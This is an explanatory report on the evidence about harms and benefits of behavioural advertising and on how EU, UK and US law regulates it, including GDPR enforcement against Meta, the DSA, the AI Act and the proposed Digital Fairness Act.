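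The evidence against the sellers is a little stronger. More of the sellers in ads had an F, the lowest grade from the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that rates companies. Customer reviews averaged 3.41 stars out of five for sellers in ads, compared with 3.53 for sellers found by search. The sellers in ads were also less well known, and the typical seller in the search results had about seven times as many monthly visitors. Ads therefore introduce people to unfamiliar shops, which can help them find good sellers but also exposes them to bad ones.

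Participants didn't find the advertised products very relevant, and rated the competing ones about as highly. In 2023, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues added a second study of similar size, which replicated the main results. It also found that the advertised products were more relevant than random ones because they included things people had already searched for. That counts against the claim that behavioural targeting mostly tells people about products they would never have found. The researchers estimated that consumers benefited least from random products and, after accounting for seller quality, slightly more from search than from ads.

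Schnadower Mustri and colleagues studied only display ads in the Chrome browser, and they caution that the findings may not extend to social media. The comparison with search is also hard to apply to someone who wasn't shopping. She can look for a cheaper seller after seeing an ad for an unfamiliar gadget, but without the ad she might never have searched for the gadget.

Moradi and colleagues describe a field experiment with ad blockers that measured more directly whether people were glad of their purchases. People who installed a blocker regretted fewer purchases, and people who removed one became less satisfied with what they had recently bought. This is some of the best evidence that ads lead people to buy things they don't end up wanting. But the experiment covered ads of every kind, so it can't show whether targeting makes the problem worse.

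### Apple's permission prompt

In April 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites. This policy, called App Tracking Transparency, let researchers see what happens when a great deal of tracking stops at once. According to the digital rights group EFF, the policy opted everyone out by default, and apps no longer received an identifier for a user unless that user agreed.

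Guy Aridor and colleagues found that revenue fell by 39.4% at the firms that relied most on Meta, mainly because they won fewer new customers. Moradi and colleagues object to how others, including France's competition authority in a 2025 decision, have used this figure. They point out that the firms were smaller and unusually dependent on Meta, that the loss was missed growth rather than an absolute decline, and that firms that could move their ads to other platforms did not lose revenue. They also ask whether the firms that lost revenue had been selling poor products at high prices, in which case customers might have benefited. That is possible, but they offer no evidence that it happened, and a loss of this size would be serious for a small firm that sells something good.

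App makers adapted better. The number of apps in Apple's store fell at first and then rose above its earlier level. Another study found that the prompt increased the number of paid apps by only 0.071% and the number of apps that sell extras by only 0.1%. If tracking were essential to free apps, the change should have been larger. Cheyre, one of the review's three authors, also led the study of app numbers.

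The prompt may also have reduced fraud. *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud* (Bian, Pagel and colleagues, 2023) compared American zip codes with different shares of iPhone users. Complaints fell most where iPhones were common, as we would expect if Apple's change reduced fraud, because the change didn't affect other phones. An early draft of the paper estimated that if 10% more people refused tracking, complaints about financial fraud in the average zip code would fall by about 3%.

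In a 2024 draft, Bian and colleagues found that the fall in complaints was concentrated among companies that tracked people intensively and lacked safeguards for their data. Wealth alone would not easily explain this pattern, although places with many iPhones are probably richer than others and the pandemic may have changed fraud there differently. In the August 2025 revision, they also report that discussion on the dark web declined and sensitive data became more expensive. Both would happen if criminals had less data to buy. The companies that collect the data may not bear the full cost of this fraud.

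### Who pays for free websites?

Researchers disagree about how much of the ad money that pays for free websites depends on tracking. When Google disabled cookies for a random group of people, publishers' average revenue from them fell by 52%. Moradi and colleagues compare this with a study of 42 million ad showings, which put the loss at 24%, and data from one large media company, in which cookies added as little as 4%. Fang and Kawaguchi, in *Estimating the Value of Retargeting in the Online Advertising Market*, found that one buyer's software bid over 60% less on Chrome when it wasn't retargeting (the remarketing described earlier). These bids don't measure how many sales the ads cause.

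All these figures come from a market in which advertisers who can't identify one reader can spend the money on another whom they can. A general ban on tracking would remove that option, and some of the money would probably go back to the publishers who had lost it. The figures therefore seem likely to overstate the cost of such a ban, though total spending on ads might also shrink.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, gives mixed evidence about what people would lose. Tracking on European news sites fell at first relative to American sites, but researchers found no significant effect on how much new content the sites produced. In Google's app store, the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2% after the law took effect, and about a third of existing apps disappeared. Moradi and colleagues point out that many of the apps that disappeared had few users and no recent updates, which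 suggests that users lost little when they went. But the drop in new apps was not limited to unpopular ones, because the number that became popular fell about as sharply as the total.

### Facebook without ads

Since 2013, Facebook has kept ads out of the main feed for a random 0.5% of its users, who stay in that group as long as they have an account. To study how much ads reduce the value of the service, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues surveyed 53,083 people in 13 countries in spring 2022, some from this group and some who saw ads as usual (*The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, 2025).

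Each person received one random offer, between $5 and $100, to give up Facebook for a month. Someone who values a month of Facebook at $40 should accept $50 and refuse $30. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that some of those who accepted would actually be paid to give it up. They then estimated the amount at which half the people in each group would refuse.

The median value people placed on the service was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them. The 91-cent difference was not statistically significant, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $3.18, about a tenth of the service's value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that either the ads bother people very little or their benefits, such as helping people discover products, make up for the annoyance.

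This is strong evidence that ads don't spoil Facebook for the typical user. Still, if the 91 cents were real, it would add up to about $11 billion a year for a billion users. People also didn't always follow through on their survey answers. Of the 381 who later received a real offer, only 170 accepted it and 113 completed the month, although some may have missed the email. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, and another had worked there during the research.

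The experiment compares ads with no ads, so it doesn't measure what targeting adds. Facebook presumably collected data on people in both groups, in which case the comparison wouldn't show any loss of privacy. The value someone puts on Facebook may also leave out the harm its ads do. A man who loses his savings to one of the scam ads discussed earlier may blame the scammer and still want to see his friends' photos.

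The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if everyone's ads disappeared. Facebook would have less money, and small firms would find it harder to compete with large ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that when online ads became less effective in the United States, markets became more concentrated and prices rose. If that is right, targeting saves money even for people who never look at an ad, and a survey of Facebook users would not measure that saving either.

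### What people say ads have done to them

Some harms involve no purchase. Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023), in *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, asked 1,275 American adults on a paid survey site whether they had recently felt violated by behavioural advertising. The 420 who said yes took the main survey, and 315 of them described what happened. The researchers sorted the accounts into four overlapping kinds of harm.

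| Harm | One participant's account |
|---|---|
| Distress | Ads matched private conversations so often that the participant believed a phone was listening |
| Loss of autonomy | Lingerie ads appeared on a work computer in front of a colleague |
| Restricted behaviour | After seeing ads about depression and PTSD, someone stopped booking therapy online and now has to phone |
| Marginalisation and trauma | Ads offered someone with a new autism diagnosis ways to become "less autistic" |

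Several accounts describe harm from ads that were accurate or even useful. A participant with a history of opiate abuse saw an ad for a treatment programme and objected only that Facebook had worked out who might need it. A transgender participant stopped using a phone around colleagues after an ad for a trans pride flag filled the screen. Neither harm would show up in a study of prices or sales.

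People can reliably report their own embarrassment and changes in their behavior, but they are much less reliable about why an ad appeared. Many participants thought their phones were eavesdropping, which Wu and colleagues call a myth. Their fear was real, but it isn't evidence that companies record conversations. The survey also can't show how common each harm is, because the researchers chose people who had already reported a bad experience. About a third of the people they screened reported one, which suggests that such experiences aren't rare, though people who take surveys for money may worry about privacy more than others do.

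The survey also didn't cover what respondents had gained from ads, or compare them with people who saw fewer ads. So it is better evidence that these harms exist than of how they compare with the benefits.

### Diagnosis by advertisement

Health ads can make people wonder whether they are ill. For *Algorithmic Self-Diagnosis from Targeted Ads*, Schoenebeck, Goray and Gunal (2025) surveyed 1,003 Americans in early 2023. Each person rated how comfortable they would be with ads on ten topics, including cancer treatment, divorce lawyers and can openers, and explained any discomfort. The researchers also spent a year reading what people posted about such ads.

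Some people took a targeted ad as the first sign that something was wrong. People who saw ads for infertility treatment or burial services wondered whether the algorithm had detected something about them, and one asked, "Do they know something I don't??" Others suspected that a spouse had been searching for a divorce lawyer.

They were probably reading too much into the ads. A fertility clinic may have targeted every woman over 30 in the city, and guesses based on purchases are often wrong, as in the earlier pregnancy example. But people who don't know why they were shown an ad can't easily dismiss the worry.

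Many answers describe what an ad *would* make someone feel, so the study can't show how many people have misdiagnosed themselves. The survey also began by telling participants that websites track their searches and purchases, which may have prompted the suspicion. Some people who wonder whether they are depressed will be right, and Schoenebeck and colleagues accept that self-diagnosis can lead to a formal diagnosis, especially for people whom doctors have ignored. An ad that sends one person to a therapist may upset several others, but the study doesn't measure either effect.

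### Gambling, alcohol and children

The survey of health ads also covered ads for gambling, alcohol and other addictive products, which did not lead people to diagnose themselves. Schoenebeck and colleagues suggest this is because heavy gamblers and drinkers already know they have a problem. The ads may still harm them, for example by sending a man who is trying to stop gambling back to the casino.

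Gambling also shows how a study of typical users can miss a serious harm. Suppose ads cause one Facebook user in 100 to lose an extra $500 a month at a casino and don't affect the other 99. The average extra loss is $5 per user, more than the $3.18 difference that the ad-free experiment was designed to detect. But the experiment measured the median user, who loses nothing extra, so its result would hardly change. The auction is likely to concentrate harm on a few users in this way, as the casino example in the first section showed.

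Alcohol sales can benefit some people and harm others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention research suggesting that digital ads may have helped American craft breweries grow. That growth is good for small firms and people who enjoy unusual beers, but may be bad for people who drink too much. Google lets people turn off alcohol and gambling ads, though topic settings have the limits described earlier.

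Children are less able than adults to recognise an ad's purpose. Moradi and colleagues cite a 2020 article in *Pediatrics* that links more exposure to advertising with worse health, including greater use of tobacco, alcohol and other drugs. The link doesn't prove that ads were the cause, since children who see many ads may also have less supervision. It also applies to advertising in general, not specifically to targeted ads.

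Limits on tracking children have drawbacks as well. After Google restricted tracking in children's Android games, developers updated the affected games less often and were more likely to withdraw them. After American regulators made YouTube stop tracking viewers of videos made for children, channels posted fewer such videos. Of the channels that had mixed children's videos with others, 42% stopped posting children's videos. Moradi and colleagues suspect that much of what disappeared was poor, because children's apps are full of low-quality ads and the easiest content to make money from isn't always the best. They may be right, but these studies counted updates and videos, which doesn't show whether the good games and videos survived.

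## What does the law forbid, and has it worked?

No major jurisdiction bans targeted advertising as a whole. Lawmakers have regulated parts of it: the data companies may use, the people they may target, political messages, manipulation, and responsibility for fraudulent ads. The European Union has rules on all of these. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a person's legal protection depends heavily on where they live.

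### Consent to the use of data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data. For behavioural advertising, this has come to mean consent, which people must give freely and with enough information. An older EU law requires consent before a website stores or reads anything inessential on a visitor's device, such as an advertising cookie. The UK kept both sets of rules when it left the EU.

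Fines under these laws can be large. In September 2025, France's data protection authority fined Google €325 million, partly for steering people towards advertising cookies when they opened an account. But the dispute with Meta shows how slowly enforcement can change a business. Meta at first argued that personalised ads were part of its contract with users, so it didn't need their consent. The Irish regulator rejected this in January 2023 and fined the company €390 million. Meta then claimed a "legitimate interest" in showing the ads, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in July 2023.

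In November 2023, Meta began asking its European users either to agree to personalised ads or to pay €9.99 a month on the web (€12.99 on a phone) for a version without ads. This is known as "pay or consent". Meta could point to the July judgment, in which the court had said that people who refuse should get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Critics replied that people do not consent freely if refusing costs them €120 a year. In April 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, largely agreed with the critics. It thought that large platforms offering only these two options would usually fail to get valid consent, and suggested adding a free option with ads that use less personal data.

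The EU's Digital Markets Act also limits how "gatekeepers", the largest platforms, may use personal data for targeted ads without consent, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta €200 million, about half a day's revenue, because the choice it gave users between paying and consenting had broken the act from March to November 2024. By the time of the fine, Meta had cut its prices and added a free version with less personalised ads. In December 2025, it agreed to present the choice more fairly.

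The law has partly worked. Europeans can now use Facebook free of charge with less profiling, but Meta took six and a half years from the start of the GDPR to offer this. The less personalised version may not be pleasant to use. On YouTube, turning personalisation off brought more ads and a larger share of scams, as an earlier section described.

In Britain, the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll sued Meta under her right to object to direct marketing. The company settled in March 2025 by agreeing to stop using her personal data to target ads at her. Six months later it introduced a British subscription from £2.99 a month, which the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, welcomed. British users can pay or consent, but they have no free third option like the European one.

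*Getting Digital Fairness Right* (2026), by the American digital rights group EFF, calls for a ban on schemes that make people pay to avoid tracking. EFF also wants companies to obey an automatic browser signal, so that people could refuse tracking once instead of on every site. A ban on charging for privacy would protect people who can't afford a subscription. Companies would then have to serve those users with ads that earn less, which is a smaller problem for Meta than for a newspaper.

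About twenty American states have general privacy laws. Most let companies use data for targeted ads until a person opts out, whereas European law requires them to ask first. Several states, including California, require websites to honour a browser's opt-out signal. In July 2025, the health website Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million to settle California's allegations that it had kept sharing data with advertisers after people opted out. The data included article titles that suggested a reader had a particular diagnosis. Maryland prohibits the sale of sensitive data even if the person agrees.

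### Children and sensitive data

Some kinds of targeting are illegal in the EU even with consent. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans two on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces. Platforms may not show ads based on profiling to people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors, or show anyone ads based on profiling that uses special category data, such as data about health, religion, politics or sexuality. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirms that the ban on using sensitive data applies even where the GDPR would otherwise allow the processing, for example because the person has explicitly consented.

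EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. The estimated action rate in Meta's auction counts as profiling whenever it is based on the viewer's own data. The ban for minors therefore applies to the delivery system as well as to the audience an advertiser selects.

The sensitive-data ban is harder to apply to a prediction. If an advertiser ticks a box marked "diabetes", the breach is obvious. But a model may predict from a woman's clicks that she is likely to buy diet pills, even though nobody has labelled any of the clicks as health data. The Court of Justice has interpreted special category data broadly, and in its July 2023 judgment it included visits to websites about sensitive subjects. The prediction may well be illegal, but a regulator would have to find out what data the model had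 used.

The best-known result so far concerns an explicit targeting category, membership of LinkedIn groups. Civil society groups complained in 2024 that advertisers could target people by this category, which might reveal their politics or religion. The Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and the company, which was not fined, switched the feature off across the EU in June 2024.

According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, the DSA also requires platforms to tell people the main reasons they received an ad and, where possible, how to change them. The largest platforms must keep a public archive of the ads they show. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, in part because its archive was too slow and incomplete for researchers to use.

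These duties apply only to online platforms. A weather app or a newspaper that auctions its own ad slots usually isn't one, so much of the real-time bidding described earlier falls outside the DSA bans, though the GDPR still applies to it.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires a website or app aimed at children under 13 to get a parent's permission before it collects their data for behavioural ads. Contextual ads don't need permission. Since April 2026, companies have also needed separate parental permission to share the data with others for targeted advertising. Disney agreed in September 2025 to pay $10 million over claims that it had failed to mark some of its YouTube videos as made for children, which let YouTube show targeted ads beside them. The Act doesn't protect children aged 13 or older, so their protection depends on state law. Maryland, for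 example, bans targeted ads to anyone a company knows, or should know, is under 18.

### Political ads

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label that identifies its sponsor. Online, a campaign may use personal data to target or deliver the ad only if it got the data from the person concerned and that person has explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling with special category data is illegal even with consent. Fines can reach 6% of annual turnover.

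Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political ads in the EU before the rules took effect, and Meta followed in July 2025. Both blamed legal uncertainty and the difficulty of complying. They may have had a point about the definition of a political ad, which also covers messages likely to influence a law or a vote. Meta's ban includes "social issue" ads, so a charity can no longer pay to promote a climate campaign on Facebook in the EU.

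The withdrawal has had more effect than any fine. It ended most political microtargeting on these platforms in the EU, and it went further than the law required, because the law still allowed campaigns to buy ads that used no personal data. The experiments on political ads suggest that a well-known party loses little, but a first-time council candidate may lose more, because ads seem most likely to matter in contests that voters know little about. Parties with large followings can still post for free, and the platforms' recommendation software still chooses who sees those posts.

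### Who answers for a fake ad?

The rules on data do little about scams, which can be profitable without any personal data. Whether the platform is liable matters more to victims. Article 6 of the DSA protects a "hosting provider" from liability for illegal material it merely stores, as long as it doesn't know about the material and removes it promptly once it does. Meta has relied on this protection for ads as well as for ordinary posts.

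On 16 September 2026, the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected Meta's hosting defence in a case described by Rijo (2026) in *German court ends Meta's hosting shield, 250,000 euros per fake ad*. Fraudsters had impersonated Finanzfluss, a German financial education company, and its co-founder Thomas Kehl. Their ads on Facebook and Instagram used Kehl's photograph to draw people into WhatsApp groups that promoted fake investments. Finanzfluss counted about 256 violations in one month of 2024. Meta took 20 days to remove one fake profile after receiving a report, and a deepfake video ad ran for 13 days and reached more than 5,000 users.

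The court reasoned that a company does more than store ads when it auctions ad slots by its own criteria. Meta has more control over an ad than the advertiser does, because it decides which ad wins. That fairly describes the auction in the first section.

Meta must stop distributing the impersonations and disclose their reach and revenue. The court also held it liable for the harm, including the money users lost. Each future breach can cost up to €250,000, so another month like the one in 2024 could cost as much as €64 million. That could give Meta far more reason to act than an ordinary settlement, but the judgment comes from a lower court and protects only one company and one man. A platform could also respond by rejecting every advertiser it doubts, including honest ones. Verifying advertisers' identities would be better, and it worked in Taiwan once the fines were large enough.

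Other European rules also press platforms to act against scams. The Commission's preliminary finding against Meta in December 2026, discussed earlier, concerns the company's system for handling scam ads. In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a payments law that would make a platform compensate banks for refunding scam victims if it knew about the scam and didn't remove it.

The UK's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, sets a more direct rule. It requires the largest social networks and search engines to run systems that prevent fraudulent ads. But the duty depends on a register of the services it covers and a code of practice, both from the communications regulator, Ofcom. After a legal challenge, Ofcom postponed the register to July 2026, with the code to follow. Three years after the act passed, the duty has not been enforced, so its effect can't yet be judged.

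### When is an ad illegal manipulation?

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans some manipulation by AI systems. A system may not use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this leads them to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also may not exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause such harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

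Both bans cover harmful effects as well as harmful objectives. That partly solves the problem of intent from the second section, where a lender asked only for applications and the delivery system selected people in debt. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines give a similar example of a banned practice, in which an algorithm aims ads for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are desperate for money.

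Under the act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation if they comply with other laws. The requirement of significant harm excludes much of the remaining advertising. The anxious viewer of the reworded toothpaste ad, for example, loses only the price of some toothpaste. Small losses to millions of people do not easily meet this test, though the guidelines allow regulators to consider harms that add up over time. No authority is known to have fined a company for an ad under Article 5.

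General consumer law is broader. Inside Privacy describes the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive as the EU's main tool against unfair and aggressive marketing. The directive already forbids traders from exploiting consumers' vulnerabilities, whether an ad is aimed at one group or at everyone. However, it doesn't define "dark patterns" (designs that trick or pressure people into a choice), which has left companies and regulators unsure what it prohibits.

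### The Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with a regulation, the Digital Fairness Act. A directive takes effect through 27 national laws, whereas a regulation applies directly. According to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation is also a legal precondition for enforcing consumer law at EU level in some cases.

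The proposal isn't law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to take positions. Companies would have 12 months to comply after it entered into force. For serious infringements across the EU, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In cross-border cases handled by national authorities, the maximum fine would be lower, but at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

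Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise significantly distort their economic behaviour. It would cover every trader with a website or app, whereas a similar rule in the DSA covers only platforms and has large exceptions. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten designs that a new blacklist would prohibit in all circumstances, including fake notifications and repeated requests to reverse a decision. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product has almost sold out, like the shoe shop's "last pair" claim in the second section.

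The Commission could add designs to this part of the blacklist without new legislation. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome that power but think it should extend to the whole blacklist, since traders deceive people offline too. A breach of the new digital rules would automatically count as unfair, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that it changed what anyone bought. But Article 10 concerns interfaces, which limits its use against targeted advertising. It would plainly cover a fake countdown on the page an ad leads to, but it's much less clear whether it would cover the choice of who sees the ad.

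Article 12 deals with that choice. It would ban ads based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the viewer is a minor, and ads based on profiling with special category data for viewers of any age. The DSA already imposes both bans on platforms, so Article 12 would mainly extend them to companies such as the weather app and the newspaper. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the think tank CERRE, had recommended the extension for minors so that all online traders would face the same rule.

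### What counts as reasonable certainty?

A trader wouldn't have to collect more data to find out whether someone is a minor. Otherwise, a law meant to limit profiling would give every website a reason to check its visitors' ages. The EDPB similarly warns platforms against age checks that identify people, and against permanently storing an age estimate. But the threshold also rewards companies for not knowing whether someone is a minor.

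Suppose a game company estimates from its existing data that 10,000 of its players each have a 70% chance of being under 18. The company can be almost sure that about 7,000 of them are minors, yet it may not be reasonably certain that any particular player is. If it isn't, it can keep showing personalised ads to all 10,000.

If the law treated 70% as certain enough, 3,000 adults would get contextual, less personalised ads by mistake. They would lose very little, whereas a mistaken ban can ruin an advertiser. That difference is a reason to set a fairly low threshold here, at least where a company already has the relevant data.

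### The ban that isn't in Article 12

The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment included a more general ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but that Article 12 of the proposal contains no such ban. Meineck (2026), in *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, also describes Article 12 as covering only minors and sensitive data. The blog is the only source for what the preferred option contained. The Commission's introduction to the proposal lends the blog's account some support by citing a mandate to tackle online profiling, "especially where consumer vulnerabilities are exploited for commercial purposes".

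The omission is odd because Article 13 would forbid harmful personalised pricing aimed at people a trader knows to be minors *or vulnerable*. A seller could therefore break the law by charging a grieving man more because of his loss, but Article 12 would let the same seller target him with the ad because of it.

The ad might still be illegal under the general rules on unfair practices, which the proposal carries over. A regulator would then have to argue the individual case. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the digital rights network EDRi, points out that this approach has done little to stop deceptive design. The proposal also rewords the test for who is vulnerable. It lists disability, age and credulity, and adds any misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair a person's judgment. Sibony and colleagues consider this progress because it recognises that circumstances can make anyone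 vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, and stresses that tiredness, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. The test would probably cover bereavement but not an exhausting week at work.

These laws apply to the four ads from the second section as follows. Some of these conclusions are uncertain because no court has ruled on such cases.

| Ad | Rule most likely to catch it | What could let it through |
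|---|---|---|
| Shoe ad with a false "one pair left" notice | Consumer law now, Article 10 in future | Weak enforcement |
| Loan ad that reaches someone in debt | AI Act, if significant harm is likely | Debt is not special category data |
| Diet ad that reaches someone with an eating disorder | DSA, if the system uses health data | Outsiders can't see what the prediction used |
| Ad reworded for an anxious personality | General consumer law | The harm is small and the viewer sees only one version |

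### Has the existing law worked?

The Commission's own study of online advertising, published two weeks before the proposal, criticizes both of the EU's main platform laws. It found that the transparency gained under the Digital Markets Act is too limited to help advertisers much, and that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to show how well large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work. The Commission's summary adds that the law has gaps, and that filling them could give users more control and make the market safer and more competitive.

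This doesn't show that the laws have achieved nothing, because outsiders can't tell whether platforms' measures have failed if the platforms don't publish useful results. But it is a serious criticism of the DSA, which relies on large platforms to assess their own risks and on outsiders to check those assessments. In its article on the study, the news site netzpolitik.org goes further and concludes that nothing lawmakers or the industry have tried so far has really worked.

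The study suggested many new rules and changes to existing ones, particularly to the two platform laws. The Commission took up few of them, if any. *Eine verpasste Chance* (Dachwitz, 2026) calls the Digital Fairness Act a missed opportunity for this reason and blames a political mood in Brussels that favours deregulation. Dachwitz wants a separate "Digital Advertising Act". A Commission official told journalists that personalised advertising remains a "lawful business model" (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*).

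British regulators aren't planning new duties either. The ICO's November 2026 report on AI in advertising finds that chatbots and AI agents create no new data protection requirements, though companies may have to do more to meet existing ones. A company that lets an agent run its campaigns remains responsible for what the agent does with personal data. It needs evidence of where its suppliers' data come from, and a contract that promises compliance isn't enough by itself.

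The ICO pays particular attention to inference. An ad system that reads a conversation can combine it with other signals to infer something the person never said and wouldn't expect a machine to guess. The company then has to know whether it is using special category data. For example, a man who asks a chatbot about early waking and loss of appetite hasn't mentioned depression, but showing him an ad for antidepressants would depend on inferring it. The ICO also sees possible benefits, since some of the new systems involve fewer companies or use less detailed data, but these benefits depend on companies designing the systems that way.

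### Should behavioural targeting be illegal?

Meineck proposes to ban all tracking and profiling for advertising and to rely on contextual ads, such as one for sports equipment in a fitness app. The main argument is that many of the harms begin with the collection of data. Location records can expose a Commission official's home even if every ad is honest and nobody responds to one. Dachwitz adds that the same data help scammers and political manipulators find their targets, and that the system also harms advertisers and publishers because they depend on Google and Meta. A ban would stop this data collection, whereas Article 12 would still let companies sort people by wealth or by how compulsively they shop.

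A ban would also spare people the banners and settings they now have to use to protect themselves, and it might be easier to enforce. A regulator would only have to show that a company had used someone's history to choose an ad, whereas now it has to show that users' consent was invalid or that a prediction used health data.

The strongest objection to a ban on all profiling is the cost to small sellers. In the experiment described earlier, the median cost of a new customer on Meta was 31% higher without shops' purchase data, and a ban would remove much more information. Some of the lost sales would go to other shops, and advertisers would move some of their budgets to contextual ads, so society would lose less than the individual sellers. But a maker of left-handed fishing reels might find few web pages suited to contextual ads for its product, and could lose sales.

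A ban would not stop all the harms either. The fake news articles described earlier reach even readers with no browsing history. A ban on profiles would also not necessarily prevent a chatbot from choosing an ad based on what someone has just confessed to it, since that ad is contextual. As software gets better at interpreting a page or a conversation, the distinction between context and profile will protect people less than it did when contextual advertising meant placing a fishing ad in an angling magazine.

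Supporters of narrower rules would keep behavioural targeting but forbid its worst uses. The existing bans on targeting minors and using sensitive data follow this approach, and a ban on exploiting vulnerability would extend it. Such rules still allow the shoe ad and focus on cases where the seller's interests and the buyer's diverge. But they depend on facts only the platform knows, such as a viewer's likely age or the basis for a prediction, and they leave the flow of data through ad auctions largely intact. Domínguez de Olazábal objects to protecting only minors from practices that harm everyone, and warns, in Ströbele Romero's report, that special rules for minors lead to more age checks.

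### The industry's objections

Advertising companies object even to the narrower rules. Before the proposal appeared, the trade association IAB Europe argued that adding to the many recent rules would contradict the EU's promise to simplify its laws. The complaint has some basis, because a large platform must already follow the GDPR, the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and consumer law, with some rules enforced by the Commission and others by national authorities. The complaint is weaker against Article 12, which exempts platforms that the DSA bans already cover and applies familiar rules to everyone else.

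FEDMA (2024), the direct marketers' federation, asked the Commission to wait for the results of its advertising study before proposing any further regulation of online ads. The Commission made its proposal 13 days after the results, which identified gaps in the law.

An industry opinion piece published by Euronews (2025) puts the benefits of personalised advertising at €100 billion or more in extra sales for EU businesses, at least €25 billion in GDP and around 600,000 jobs. It criticises the Commission for citing €7.9 billion in harm to consumers from online problems without weighing that figure against the benefits. Asking for that comparison is reasonable, but these numbers don't provide it. The €100 billion figure matches one in *Personalised advertising in the EU*, a report by Thelle, Woltmann and colleagues that Google commissioned. Sales are also a poor measure of benefit, because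 they include production costs and purchases that people later regret. The piece's own GDP estimate is only about a quarter as large.

The piece also reports that at least 75% of small and medium-sized firms say they would struggle to find customers without personalised ads. This fits the experiment on Meta's advertisers, which found that small firms had the most to lose. It is an argument against a complete ban, but it has little bearing on Article 12, since few small firms need to know a customer's religion or illness, or to profile a child.

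The Commission more recently estimated that the Digital Fairness Act and its companion measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of their lost time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal. This estimate is no better a guide to ad policy, because it also covers subscriptions, games and addictive design. Neither side has published a figure for a ban on ads that exploit vulnerability, which Article 12 leaves out but the Parliament and the Council can still add. The ban would cost most sellers nothing if lawmakers defined it well. It would need to cover the delivery system's predictions as well as the audiences that advertisers choose.
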